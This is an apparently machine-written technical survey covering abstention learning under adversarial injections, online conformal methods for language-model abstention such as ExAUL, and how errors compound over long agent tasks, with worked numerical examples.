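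Both learners need to know the clean distribution in great detail. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the required quantities naively would take T^(O(d)) samples. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the 2023 learner has to recognize when a probability falls below 10^(−60), which no sample of clean inputs could show directly.

### What a learner loses by not knowing the clean distribution

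A learner without access to the clean distribution might try to estimate it from past inputs. To estimate ρ₁, for instance, it could leave out one past example at a time and count how often the remaining examples fail to settle the omitted example's label. An adversary can spoil this estimate by injecting many copies of one example. The copies settle one another's labels, so the share of unsettled examples falls towards zero, although the copies give the learner no more information about the next clean input.

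In 2023, Goel and colleagues could avoid this problem only for special families, such as rectangles, where an input has the label 1 if each of its p measurements lies within some range. Their learner keeps the smallest box that contains all the known 1s. For an undecided input outside the box, it answers 0 only if expanding the box to include that input would take in new measurements from at least m past examples. If the answer is wrong, the box expands and takes in at least m new measurements. A stream of T inputs has only pT measurements, so there are at most pT/m mistakes.

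Most of the later work reuses their argument for abstentions. A clean input is attackable if an adversary could make the learner abstain on it by injecting correctly labeled examples. For rectangles, at most 2(m + p) of the first i clean inputs are attackable. Every order of the clean inputs is equally likely, so the latest one is attackable with probability at most 2(m + p)/i. Summing these probabilities over all rounds gives about 2(m + p) log T false abstentions. With the best choice of m, mistakes and false abstentions both grow roughly as √(pT). Goel and colleagues proved a similar result for families with VC dimension 1. Over a million rounds, their bounds for such families are about 7,400 mistakes and 3,700 false abstentions.

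When the learner knows the distribution, the corresponding figures are 48 and 2. *Optimal Lower Bounds and New Upper Bounds for Sequential Prediction with Abstention* (Edelman and Goel, 2025) showed that much of this difference is unavoidable, because some families with VC dimension 1 force a total error of order √T on any learner that doesn't know the distribution.

Their example for a stream of a million rounds uses a tree in which every node has 1,000 children. The correct rule assigns the label 1 to the nodes on one path down from the root and 0 to all others. The stream is divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block shows randomly drawn children of one node on the path, and exactly one of that node's children has the label 1. The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and injects all the others.

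On average, each block has about 430 rounds that show a child the learner hasn't seen before while the child with the label 1 is still unknown. If the learner answers in such a round, it is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000. If it abstains, the abstention is false with probability 1/1,000, since every block looks equally likely to be the clean one. Over 1,000 blocks, the expected error is about 430 either way. A learner that knew the clean distribution would recognize the clean block. It could answer 0 there until the child with the label 1 appeared, abstain in all the other blocks, and make at most one mistake in the whole stream.

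### From special families to all of them

Edelman and Goel also found a learner for straight lines that divide a plane into two labelled halves. Its total error is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This was notable because Blum and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a learner without abstention can't learn such lines reliably when an attacker adds truthfully labelled training points. In that setting, the attacker may use any number of points to spoil the answer to one test input. In the injection model, the learner must also do well on the injected points, but spoiling the answer to one clean input adds only one error to the total.

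*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first result that covers every family of finite VC dimension. Its algorithm, AbstainBoost, relies on some early rounds being clean, even though the learner can't tell which. For every set of rounds up to a certain size, it creates a candidate learner that treats exactly those rounds as clean and estimates shattering probabilities from them. One of these candidates has the correct set, so it makes few mistakes and few false abstentions.

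AbstainBoost then has to do nearly as well as this one candidate, out of an enormous number. It drops any candidate that has made too many mistakes. A remaining candidate that answers often must be right most of the time, so the algorithm ignores each candidate's first answers and takes a majority vote among the candidates that keep answering. If too few do, it repeats the procedure with a lower quorum, and it abstains only when no answers are left.

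Over T rounds against an oblivious adversary, AbstainBoost makes at most on the order of T^(3a) mistakes and, up to logarithmic factors, d²T^(1−a) false abstentions, for any a between 0 and 1/3. At a = 1/4, both bounds grow roughly as T^(3/4). The logarithmic factor is so large that, even with d = 1 and a leading constant of 1, the bound on false abstentions falls below T only after about half a billion rounds.

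Yu and Blanchard also proved that, for some family of VC dimension 1, an adversary can force any learner to make either T^a/32 mistakes or T^(1−a)/2 false abstentions on average. A learner that makes only a logarithmic number of mistakes must therefore abstain falsely in nearly a fixed share of rounds. This trade-off remains even if the learner sees every label, whereas the learner of Gangrade and colleagues faced a trade-off with the same exponents because it saw labels only when it abstained.

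Blanchard and colleagues closed the remaining gap. When the distribution is unknown and the adversary is oblivious, their learner makes at most order T^a mistakes and at most order dT^(1−a) false abstentions, for any 0 ≤ a < 1. They also proved that no learner can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor for all families.

This learner uses a potential too, but computes it from past examples. A set of these examples is unsettled if the labels of all the others would still allow the set any combination of labels. An unsettled set of size k adds b^k to the potential, and the empty set adds 1. The potential doesn't estimate anything about the clean distribution, so the adversary has no estimate to spoil. The rule for abstaining is the same, including the limit of three quarters.

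The weight b is now well below 1. A new example can raise the potential by at most a factor of 1 + b, and a mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4. The potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, so its growth over T rounds must offset the reductions from mistakes, which limits mistakes to about 3.5bT.

Because no unsettled set has more than d members, any history contains at most about 2d/b examples on which the learner would have abstained had they come last. As with rectangles, the i-th clean input is one of these examples with probability at most about 2d/(bi). Adding up these probabilities leaves a factor of log T in the bound on false abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues remove this factor by giving older examples more weight.

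The table compares the bounds for d = 10 and a million rounds. For the unknown distribution, it uses the version that gives no extra weight to older examples, because that version's constants are explicit.

| Clean distribution | Weight b | Mistakes, at most | Expected false abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| Known | 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| Unknown | 0.01 | 33,400 | 14,800 |
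| Unknown | 0.00316 | 10,900 | 38,700 |
| Unknown | 0.001 | 3,460 | 98,500 |

In the fourth row, b is √(d/T), the value that balances the two errors in the theory, and the total is about 5% of all rounds. The upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow with d and T. For these values, the explicit lower bound on the total is √(dT)/1,024, or about 3 errors, so the best achievable total could be far below 49,600.

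### Adversaries that react, and labels that stay hidden

When the distribution of clean inputs is known, the guarantee is the same whether or not the adversary reacts to the learner, because the proof relies only on each clean input being drawn independently of everything before it.

When the distribution is unknown, the proof for general families relies on reordering the clean inputs while keeping the injected ones fixed. This argument fails against an adaptive adversary, whose injections depend on the order of the clean inputs. The 2023 learners for rectangles and for VC dimension 1 don't have this weakness, because in their proofs a clean input is attackable if any injected examples could make the learner abstain on it.

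For other families, Yu and Blanchard also require a finite reduction dimension. This limits how many different sets of rules can remain after a small number of labelled examples, when the sets are distinguished only by how their rules label any n given test inputs. Lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents satisfy this condition. For such families, Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same trade-off between T^a and T^(1−a) as for oblivious adversaries, again by combining many candidates, each based on a guess about which rounds were clean.

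The additional factors make this result useful only when the number of rounds is very large. For linear classifiers with p measurements, the bound on mistakes over T rounds contains the term p⁵ log⁵ T. With two measurements and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million, or 16 times the number of rounds. It is still unknown whether any learner can handle every family of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary.

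The learner may also see labels only when it answers, as in the experiments of Cortes and colleagues. With a known distribution, this changes nothing, since the learner uses a label only after a mistake. With an unknown distribution, it would be wrong to store just the labelled examples, because the learner's own decisions determine which examples get labels, and the stored clean examples are then no longer exchangeable. Blanchard and colleagues keep every past input without its label, use labels only to discard rules after mistakes, and bring back all the rules at regular intervals. Against an oblivious adversary, this adds a term of order d log³ T to the false abstentions and otherwise changes only the constants. (They report that they used GPT-5.6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra to improve parts of the proofs for hidden labels and adaptive adversaries, and that they checked the results themselves.)

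### Truthful labels, small families and a fixed clean distribution

All these bounds assume that there are two labels and that some rule in the family is right in every round. They don't cover an attacker who can also falsify the feedback, or an honest labeller who sometimes makes mistakes. Even a few wrong labels can make a learner discard the correct rule. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) takes a first step towards handling noisy labels with a learner that tolerates random label errors. The result covers only thresholds on an interval, and the learner needs to know the clean distribution.

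Computation is another obstacle. The learners for thresholds, intervals and rectangles are simple to run, but Blanchard and colleagues expect that computing their potential would typically take time exponential in d, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists. After a million rounds with d = 10, for example, about 3 × 10^53 sets of ten past examples might be unsettled.

The clean distribution must also stay fixed, so injected inputs can't affect the clean ones that follow. This assumption is reasonable for a filter that judges unrelated messages, but not for a software agent that reads a planted instruction and then edits files it will read again, because its later clean inputs then depend on the attack. With an unknown distribution, an oblivious adversary and full feedback, the assumption can be relaxed slightly to let the adversary choose the clean inputs too, provided they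 arrive in random order.

If the clean distribution changes, only the bound on false abstentions stops holding. The proofs of the mistake bounds don't rely on clean inputs coming from a particular distribution. In the example with d = 10 and b = 1,000,000, even a learner that was given the wrong distribution makes at most 480 mistakes, as long as the labels are truthful and the family contains the correct rule. But it may abstain on far more clean inputs than the false-abstention bound suggests, and it cannot tell that these abstentions were false.

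## How is the error rate of answers held down when data drift and feedback is partial?

A threshold that worked on old data can miss its error target when the inputs change, as happened when Shen moved thresholds from ARC to TruthfulQA. A system that learns after each round whether it was right can keep correcting its threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proves that a simple correction brings the long-run error rate to its target for any sequence of data.

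Their method starts from split conformal prediction, in which a permitted error α determines how large the prediction sets are. Adaptive conformal inference replaces this fixed α with a working level that changes after every round:

new level = old level + γ(α − err)

Here α is still the target, err is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

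The proof sums the updates over T rounds. The intermediate levels cancel, so the total change in the level is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Once the level falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer and can't miss, so the level rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the method returns an empty set and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far the number of misses can be from αT.

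If the level starts at 0.1 in this example, the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 21 or fall short of it by at most 181, however long the stream is. The miss rate is therefore at most 12.1% over 1,000 rounds and between 8.2% and 10.2% over 10,000 rounds. The argument uses no probability, so the bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the data.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a target coverage of 90%. They show results for four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. One was the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility often fell outside the fixed-level sets during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each set had an independent 10% chance of missing.

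A larger γ makes the sets adjust faster to change, but also makes them swing between too large and too small. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes a related drawback of keeping the average error very close to its target. If the gap between the two must shrink like T^(−β), the worst-case disagreement with an ideal method grows like √T for β up to 1/2, and like T^β for larger β. With a constant step size, the gap shrinks like 1/T, so β is 1.

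### Right on average and useless every time

When data drift, the guarantee for each new input no longer holds. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains that a guarantee on the average error rate over all inputs replaces it, and that a method can meet this guarantee and still be useless.

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline that, for a 90% target, returns the set of all possible answers nine times, then an empty set once, and repeats. Its coverage is exactly 90% after every ten rounds on any data, but none of its sets helps the user.

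*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) shows that measuring regret as well as coverage rules out this behaviour. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the correct answer always has a score of 0.5. The usual loss for a 90% target is 0.1 per unit when the cut-off is too high and 0.9 per unit when it is too low. A full set then has a loss of 0.05 and an empty one 0.45, so a cycle with nine full sets for each empty one averages 0.09 per round. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 has no loss, so the baseline's regret grows by 90 every 1,000 rounds. A method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds can't repeat this cycle indefinitely.

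A system can also meet an average error target by abstaining often, even if its answers are unreliable. Kotte adapts the update to language models by moving a confidence threshold after each round, and counts an abstention as a round without an error. This controls the share of all rounds with a wrong answer, which can be much lower than the selective risk. A model that answers one question in five and gets half of those wrong has a selective risk of 50%, but makes a mistake in only 10% of rounds.

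### A rating only when the model answers

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback after every round on whether its prediction set contained the correct answer. A chatbot's users rarely provide that. They may click thumbs-down on a wrong answer, but if the chatbot abstains, they can't rate the answer it withheld.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proposes an algorithm called ExAUL for drifting data and partial feedback. In each round, a language model drafts an answer, and a scoring function gives the draft a confidence between 0 and 1. ExAUL draws a threshold at random, using probabilities that it updates over time. It shows the draft if its confidence is at least the threshold, and otherwise says "I don't know". The user rates each answer shown. The questions may come from an adaptive adversary, as long as it can't foresee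 the current random draw.

Choosing the confidence threshold is a bandit problem in which each threshold is one action, or "arm". The thresholds form a grid from 0, at which the system always answers, to 1, at which it always abstains because its confidence is always below 1.

The loss of a round is (a + λd)/(1 + λ). For an abstention, a is 1 and d is the target error rate α. For an answer, a is 0, and d is 1 if the answer is wrong or 0 if it is right. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much errors count relative to abstentions. With α = 0.1 and λ = 100, a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer 0.99 and an abstention 0.109.

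When the loss is rescaled so that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of α + 1/λ, or 0.11. These are the penalties in Chow's rule with c = 0.11. If the score ranks answers well, the best threshold withholds any group of answers that is wrong more than 11% of the time, even if the overall error rate would still be below 10% with that group included. ExAUL can therefore abstain more than its target requires and end up with an error rate well below that target.

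### Learning about many thresholds from one rating

ExAUL builds on the bandit algorithm Exp3-IX, which modifies Exp3. Exp3 weights its arms as Hedge does and, like EXP3-ABS, divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it. The resulting estimates can vary widely. If an arm with a 1% probability of being chosen has a loss of 1, Exp3 records 100 when it chooses the arm and 0 otherwise. *Explore no more* (2015) explains that this variation prevents a regret bound that holds with high probability.

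Exp3-IX adds a small constant to the divisor. With a constant of 0.01, the recorded loss in this example is 50. The estimates are slightly too low on average, but they vary much less. The underestimate is largest, relative to the true loss, for arms the algorithm rarely chooses, so it doesn't rule those arms out. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes this as "merely pretending to explore", because it has the effect of trying arms at random without actually doing so.

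Plain Exp3-IX would learn the loss of only one threshold per round, but ExAUL can infer the losses of others, which Lee and colleagues call feedback unlocking. Suppose the draft has a confidence of 0.7. If ExAUL draws a threshold of 0.6, it shows the draft, and one rating gives the loss of every threshold up to 0.7, because ExAUL would have shown the same draft at any of them. If it draws 0.8, it abstains, as it would at any threshold above 0.7, and the loss of an abstention is known without a rating.

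ExAUL divides the loss by the combined probability of all the thresholds that would have made the same decision, plus a constant. Since the thresholds split into only two groups by decision in any round, the regret bound no longer grows with the square root of the number of thresholds. For 10,000 rounds and 100 thresholds, ExAUL's regret is at most about 1,030 with 95% confidence, while the bound for plain Exp3-IX is more than 7,000.

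After showing an answer, ExAUL could also compute the loss of every threshold that would have abstained, because the loss for abstaining is fixed. It does not use this information, but the algorithm of Cortes and colleagues does.

### From regret to wrong answers

Regret compares ExAUL with the best fixed threshold, but users care about the share of answers that are wrong. The two are linked by the threshold of 1, which always abstains. Its total loss is simply that of T abstentions, and ExAUL's total loss can exceed this by at most its regret R. If ExAUL gives n answers, its T − n abstentions cancel against T − n of those T abstentions. What remains is the lemma that converts regret into errors:

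wrong answers − αn ≤ (n + (1 + λ)R)/λ

The left side is the number of wrong answers beyond what the target allows. The lemma holds for any learner that uses this loss, whatever feedback it receives.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and 100 thresholds, with λ = 100 and an illustrative regret of 215. If ExAUL answers every question, it gives at most 317 more wrong answers than the target allows, so its selective risk (the error rate among its answers) is at most about 3 percentage points above the target. If it answers only 1,000 questions, the limit falls to 227 extra wrong answers, but these are spread over fewer answers, so selective risk can be up to about 23 percentage points above the target. With a target of 10%, selective risk is then guaranteed to be at most about 33%.

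The guarantee weakens because regret can build up in all 10,000 rounds, including those in which ExAUL abstains. Regret accounts for about 217 of the permitted extra errors in both cases, and these raise the permitted error rate more when there are fewer answers. With a 10% target and fewer than 244 answers, the bound would allow every answer to be wrong.

A regret of 215 is also optimistic, because it equals √(T ln H), where H is the number of thresholds, and leaves out the constants in the theorem. With the proven regret limit of about 1,030, the error rate could be 0.11 above the target if ExAUL answers every question. If it answers 1,000, the theorem gives no useful limit on the error rate.

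### Trivia questions and simulated users

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers. The confidence score measured how well an answer agreed with five others the model sampled for the same question. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, simulated the user by rating the answers with access to the correct ones.

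The table shows selective risk after 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with a target of 20%. The last column is for a version of Hedge that also receives ratings for withheld answers.

| Model | Always answering | Exp3-IX | ExAUL | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 24.6% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% | 34.4% | 19.9% | 17.2% |

ExAUL's error rate was much lower than the limit its theorem guarantees. With the 1,000 thresholds that Lee and colleagues used, that limit is 7.5 percentage points above the target even if the model answers every question. Plain Exp3-IX missed the target for both models and needed a far longer stream to get close to it.

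In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano wrote short passages in answer to ambiguous questions, and ExAUL went through the 3,528 claims in them five times, deciding which to keep. With a target error rate of 30%, ExAUL lowered the error rate from 47.8% to 25.4% and kept 31.8% of the claims. A score that perfectly separated correct from incorrect claims could have kept 70% at the same error rate. ExAUL threw out more than half of the correct claims, partly because it lowered the error rate further than the target required.

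Selective risk can be near the target overall and still differ widely between kinds of question. In streams of 60,000 questions with a target of 10%, GPT-5.4 had an overall selective risk of 7.0% when a random fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions, and 13.8% when four fifths did. Whatever the mix, the error rate stayed at about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA. Someone who asks only the harder kind of question could therefore get twice the target error rate while the stream as a whole meets the target.

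The confidence score can also make low error targets unreachable. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers tied at the highest confidence, and 14.8% of these were wrong. No threshold can separate tied answers, so for any target clearly below 14.8%, ExAUL moves towards always abstaining. The few answers it still gives can have an error rate well above the target. The lemma allows this because it limits the number of excess errors, which only weakly limits their share when answers are rare.

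In one of two further experiments that used language models as users, GPT-5.4-mini asked GPT-5.4 questions about a passage of text for up to ten turns before moving to another passage. After 15,000 questions, the selective risk was about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention. It was still above the 10% target but falling.

In the other experiment, GPT-5.4-mini acted as an adversary that was given ExAUL's past decisions and picked questions to cause failures. It began with hard questions, which made ExAUL abstain often, and then mixed in easy questions on which GPT-5.4 had low confidence. ExAUL stayed below its 20% target over 15,000 rounds. This adversary is weaker than the one in the theorem, because it had no access to the algorithm or the confidence scores and had to choose from a list of candidate questions.

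All of these error rates depend on the simulated ratings. GPT-5.4-nano disagreed with human annotators on 8.3% of about 4,300 answers, which is large relative to a 10% target. Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some ratings to test the effect of such errors. ExAUL's error rate exceeded a 20% target by at most 0.8 percentage points with up to 10% of ratings flipped, and by at most 2.9 points with 20% flipped. ExAUL is designed to receive a rating for every answer it shows, but real users may leave most answers unrated.

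### When only abstentions reveal the answer

Gangrade and colleagues study the opposite problem, in which the learner sees the correct answer only when it abstains. Their example is a smart speaker that can abstain by sending hard requests to a larger model on a server. If users also rate the answers they see, the developer gets feedback whether the system answers or abstains, and can use methods for full feedback.

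The learner has a list of N rules, each of which answers some inputs and abstains on others. It discards a rule as soon as it sees the rule give a wrong answer. If all the remaining rules agree on an input, it follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with a fixed probability p to obtain the correct label, and otherwise gives an answer that at least one remaining rule supports.

These random checks work even against an adaptive adversary, because the adversary can't predict which rounds the learner will check. If p is 1%, a rule has only a 0.7% chance of making 500 mistakes undetected. Every mistake the learner makes is also a mistake of some remaining rule, so detecting bad rules early limits the learner's mistakes. The checks add about pT abstentions over T rounds.

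For a million rounds, ten rules and p = 10%, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the learner makes at most about 5,400 mistakes and 100,800 more abstentions than the best error-free rule makes. The limit on mistakes grows slightly faster than the number of rules, so with 600 rules the limit is about 545,000 mistakes. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a modified learner with 600 rules makes at most about 22,300 mistakes on average.

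Gangrade and colleagues tested the modified learner with 600 rules on CIFAR-10 photographs and gas-sensor readings. In the sensor task, the rules used eight sensors, and abstaining meant consulting a model that used all sixteen. Over 500 rounds, the learner came close to the best combinations of mistakes and abstentions that any of the 600 rules could have achieved in hindsight. The theorem requires a rule that makes no errors, but none of the 600 met that condition, so the learner had to keep rules with a small error rate, a change the proof doesn't cover.

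Gangrade's learner is designed to keep its total number of mistakes negligible compared with T as T grows, while ExAUL allows a constant error rate among its answers. The first goal makes sense only if some useful rule is almost never wrong. If every rule that answers makes mistakes, the best error-free rule is the one that always abstains, and a learner can match its abstention rate simply by never answering.

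Newer work on prediction sets assumes that the system learns the correct answer only if its set contains it. Lee and colleagues cite two such methods, one by Ge and colleagues (2024) for inputs from a fixed distribution and one by Yang and colleagues (2026) for inputs from an adversary. When the set does not contain the correct answer, the system still learns that it missed.

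## How do errors accumulate over a long task?

A single wrong step in a task such as booking a trip or repairing a program can spoil the whole result, whereas a wrong answer in one round of the online protocol doesn't affect the other rounds. In the simplest model, each of k steps is right with the same probability p, independently of the others, so the task succeeds with probability p^k. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 36.6% of the time.

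We can use conditional rates to calculate the probability that all k steps are right, even if the steps are not independent. By the chain rule, this is the probability that step 1 is right, times the probability that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on. Each factor is the success rate of a step among runs with no earlier errors. In the coin example of Lin and colleagues, the second factor is 1 if both steps need heads and 0 if they need opposite sides, which gives the correct task success rates of 1/2 and 0.

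If each conditional rate is at least p, the task succeeds with probability at least p^k, no matter how the steps depend on each other. But the rates for late steps take many runs to measure. With 99% accuracy per step, only about 37 of 100 test runs reach step 100 without an error, and only those count towards the rate for that step.

The union bound needs only the overall error rate of each step. For 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each, it limits the chance of at least one error to 10%, close to the 9.5% chance if errors were independent. With an error rate of 1% each, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative, while the chance under independence would be 63.4%.

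### How many steps before success falls to 50%?

Setting p^t equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives

t = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number of steps the model's horizon length. The table shows horizon lengths, rounded to whole steps, for three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
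|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

At high accuracy, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of tasks that models complete keeps growing exponentially. They cite measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

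METR measures task length by the time a person would need. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant-hazard model for such data, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task. Success then falls exponentially with length. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the ratio between two such horizons is the same for every agent. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time should complete 3.2-hour tasks 80% of the time.

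Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon below 0.32. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per hour for half of the tasks and 1 per hour for the other half. The 50% horizon is then about 108 minutes and the 80% horizon about 26 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. The hazard is constant within each task, but failures on the harder tasks come early, so average success drops quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

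A hazard that rises during a task has the opposite effect and raises the ratio, to about 0.57 if the hazard grows in proportion to elapsed time. The two effects can cancel, so even a measured ratio of 0.32 wouldn't show that the hazard is constant.

The time a person needs for a task may also be a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes METR's trend as measured but not a settled law. According to the survey, researchers dispute whether the measure is comparable across generations of models and whether it applies to messier real work.

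### When one mistake changes the inputs that follow

The formulas above use a system's error rates on inputs that its own earlier steps helped produce. A developer may know only the system's error rate on inputs from someone else's runs. This is usual in imitation learning, where a learner trains on records of what an expert did in each state, such as how a driver steered at each view of the road.

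*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost of a learner that imitates an expert, and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total cost is at most T²ε higher than the expert's. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 10. The extra cost would be only 0.1 if each mistake cost 1 and had no effect on later steps.

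By the union bound, the learner departs from the expert's path with probability at most Tε, which gives one factor of T. The other arises because the learner may then do badly in every remaining step. The bound on total loss is therefore quadratic in T, but the probability of any mistake in the run still grows at most linearly.

Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives an example with three states in which the loss is this large. From the starting state, the expert moves to a good state and stays there, earning a reward of 1 in each later step. The learner copies the expert perfectly in the good state, but at the start it moves to a bad state with probability Tε. Averaged over the expert's run, its error rate is ε. The expert never visited the bad state, so the learner has no data on how to act there and stays there without reward. With the same numbers, the learner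 makes the wrong first move 10% of the time and then loses all 99 rewards, for an average loss of 9.9.

Mistakes can also persist by corrupting the next input, as in a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen from 2006. Its formula for the expected number of mistakes matches that of a system that must copy a single bit from step to step and flips it with probability ε at each step. After a flip, every later copy is wrong until another flip corrects it. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.1%, the system flips the bit 0.1 times on average but gives about 4.7 wrong outputs.

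### Training on the learner's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, an algorithm that collects the missing data. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then acts by itself while the expert records the right action for each state the learner reaches, and it retrains on everything collected so far. After several repetitions, the data include the states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

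If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits on its own runs, its expected cost over a task of T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The proof replaces the learner with the expert in the last step, then in the last two steps, and so on. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the two disagree in the newly replaced step.

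If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small. With u = 3 and the same T and ε as before, the extra cost is at most 0.3 instead of 10. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

Ross and colleagues treat each repetition of DAgger as a round of online learning to show that the method finds a policy with a low error rate on its own runs. The loss in each round is the current policy's error rate in the states it visits. If regret is low, at least one of the policies must do about as well on its own runs as the best single policy does on average over all the rounds. That average error rate may be higher than the error rate on the expert's runs, because a single policy has to handle more kinds of states. DAgger did better than earlier methods in experiments with a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

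### When the length of the task matters

DAgger needs an expert available throughout training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a learner can often avoid the quadratic loss using only recorded runs. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The learner's expected loss is at most R times this probability, where R is the largest total reward a run can have.

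The learner chooses the policy that gives the highest probability to the expert's recorded actions, which is also how developers train language models on text. Suppose one of N candidate policies is the expert's, the learner has n recorded runs, and R is the maximum total reward per run. With confidence 1 − δ, the learner's expected loss is at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n. With a million candidates, 10,000 runs and a reward of 1 for completing the task, the loss is at most 1.4% at 95% confidence, whether each run has 20 steps or 20,000.

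The example with three states is consistent with this result. Each recorded run contains the starting state once, so more runs make the learner less likely to choose the wrong first move. The probability of a wrong first move is Tε, so the number of runs limits Tε directly. A longer task then lowers ε rather than raising the probability of failure.

The bound can still depend on the length of the task, T, through R or N. If every step earns a reward, R is proportional to T. If the learner also needs a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of N is proportional to T too, and the loss is again quadratic in T. Most modern systems use the same parameters at every step, so their loss grows at most linearly.

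Foster and colleagues also prove that, for learners that share parameters across steps, querying the expert during training can't improve this linear growth in general, even if mistakes are easy to correct. The result assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose from, so DAgger may still help when none of them matches the expert. Experts who act randomly are harder to imitate, because the loss shrinks only with the square root of n. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss as a share of the possible reward did not grow with longer runs.

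### Adding numbers turn after turn

Language models also read their own earlier output, including any mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues tested how this affects performance on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

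All but the two smallest models were almost always right in the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often. If Qwen3-32B's accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per turn.

Accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. The models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less susceptible to it.

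Self-conditioning can't reduce the share of error-free runs. By the chain rule, that share is a product of the probabilities of getting each step right, each conditional on a history without errors. The early failures of Qwen3-32B must therefore come from mistakes it makes on correct histories. After the first mistake, self-conditioning adds further errors and makes recovery less likely, much as the learner in the imitation example can't act well in the bad state.

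Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. They may have learned to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern, or they may have ignored the history because the software removed their earlier reasoning. Asking models to recheck their totals did not reliably help. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task no longer depends on older turns.

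Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three sets of more realistic agent tasks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but cautioned that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is a matter of judgement.

Reasoning also lets models complete more steps within a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude about one in 1,900. Without reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six numbers.

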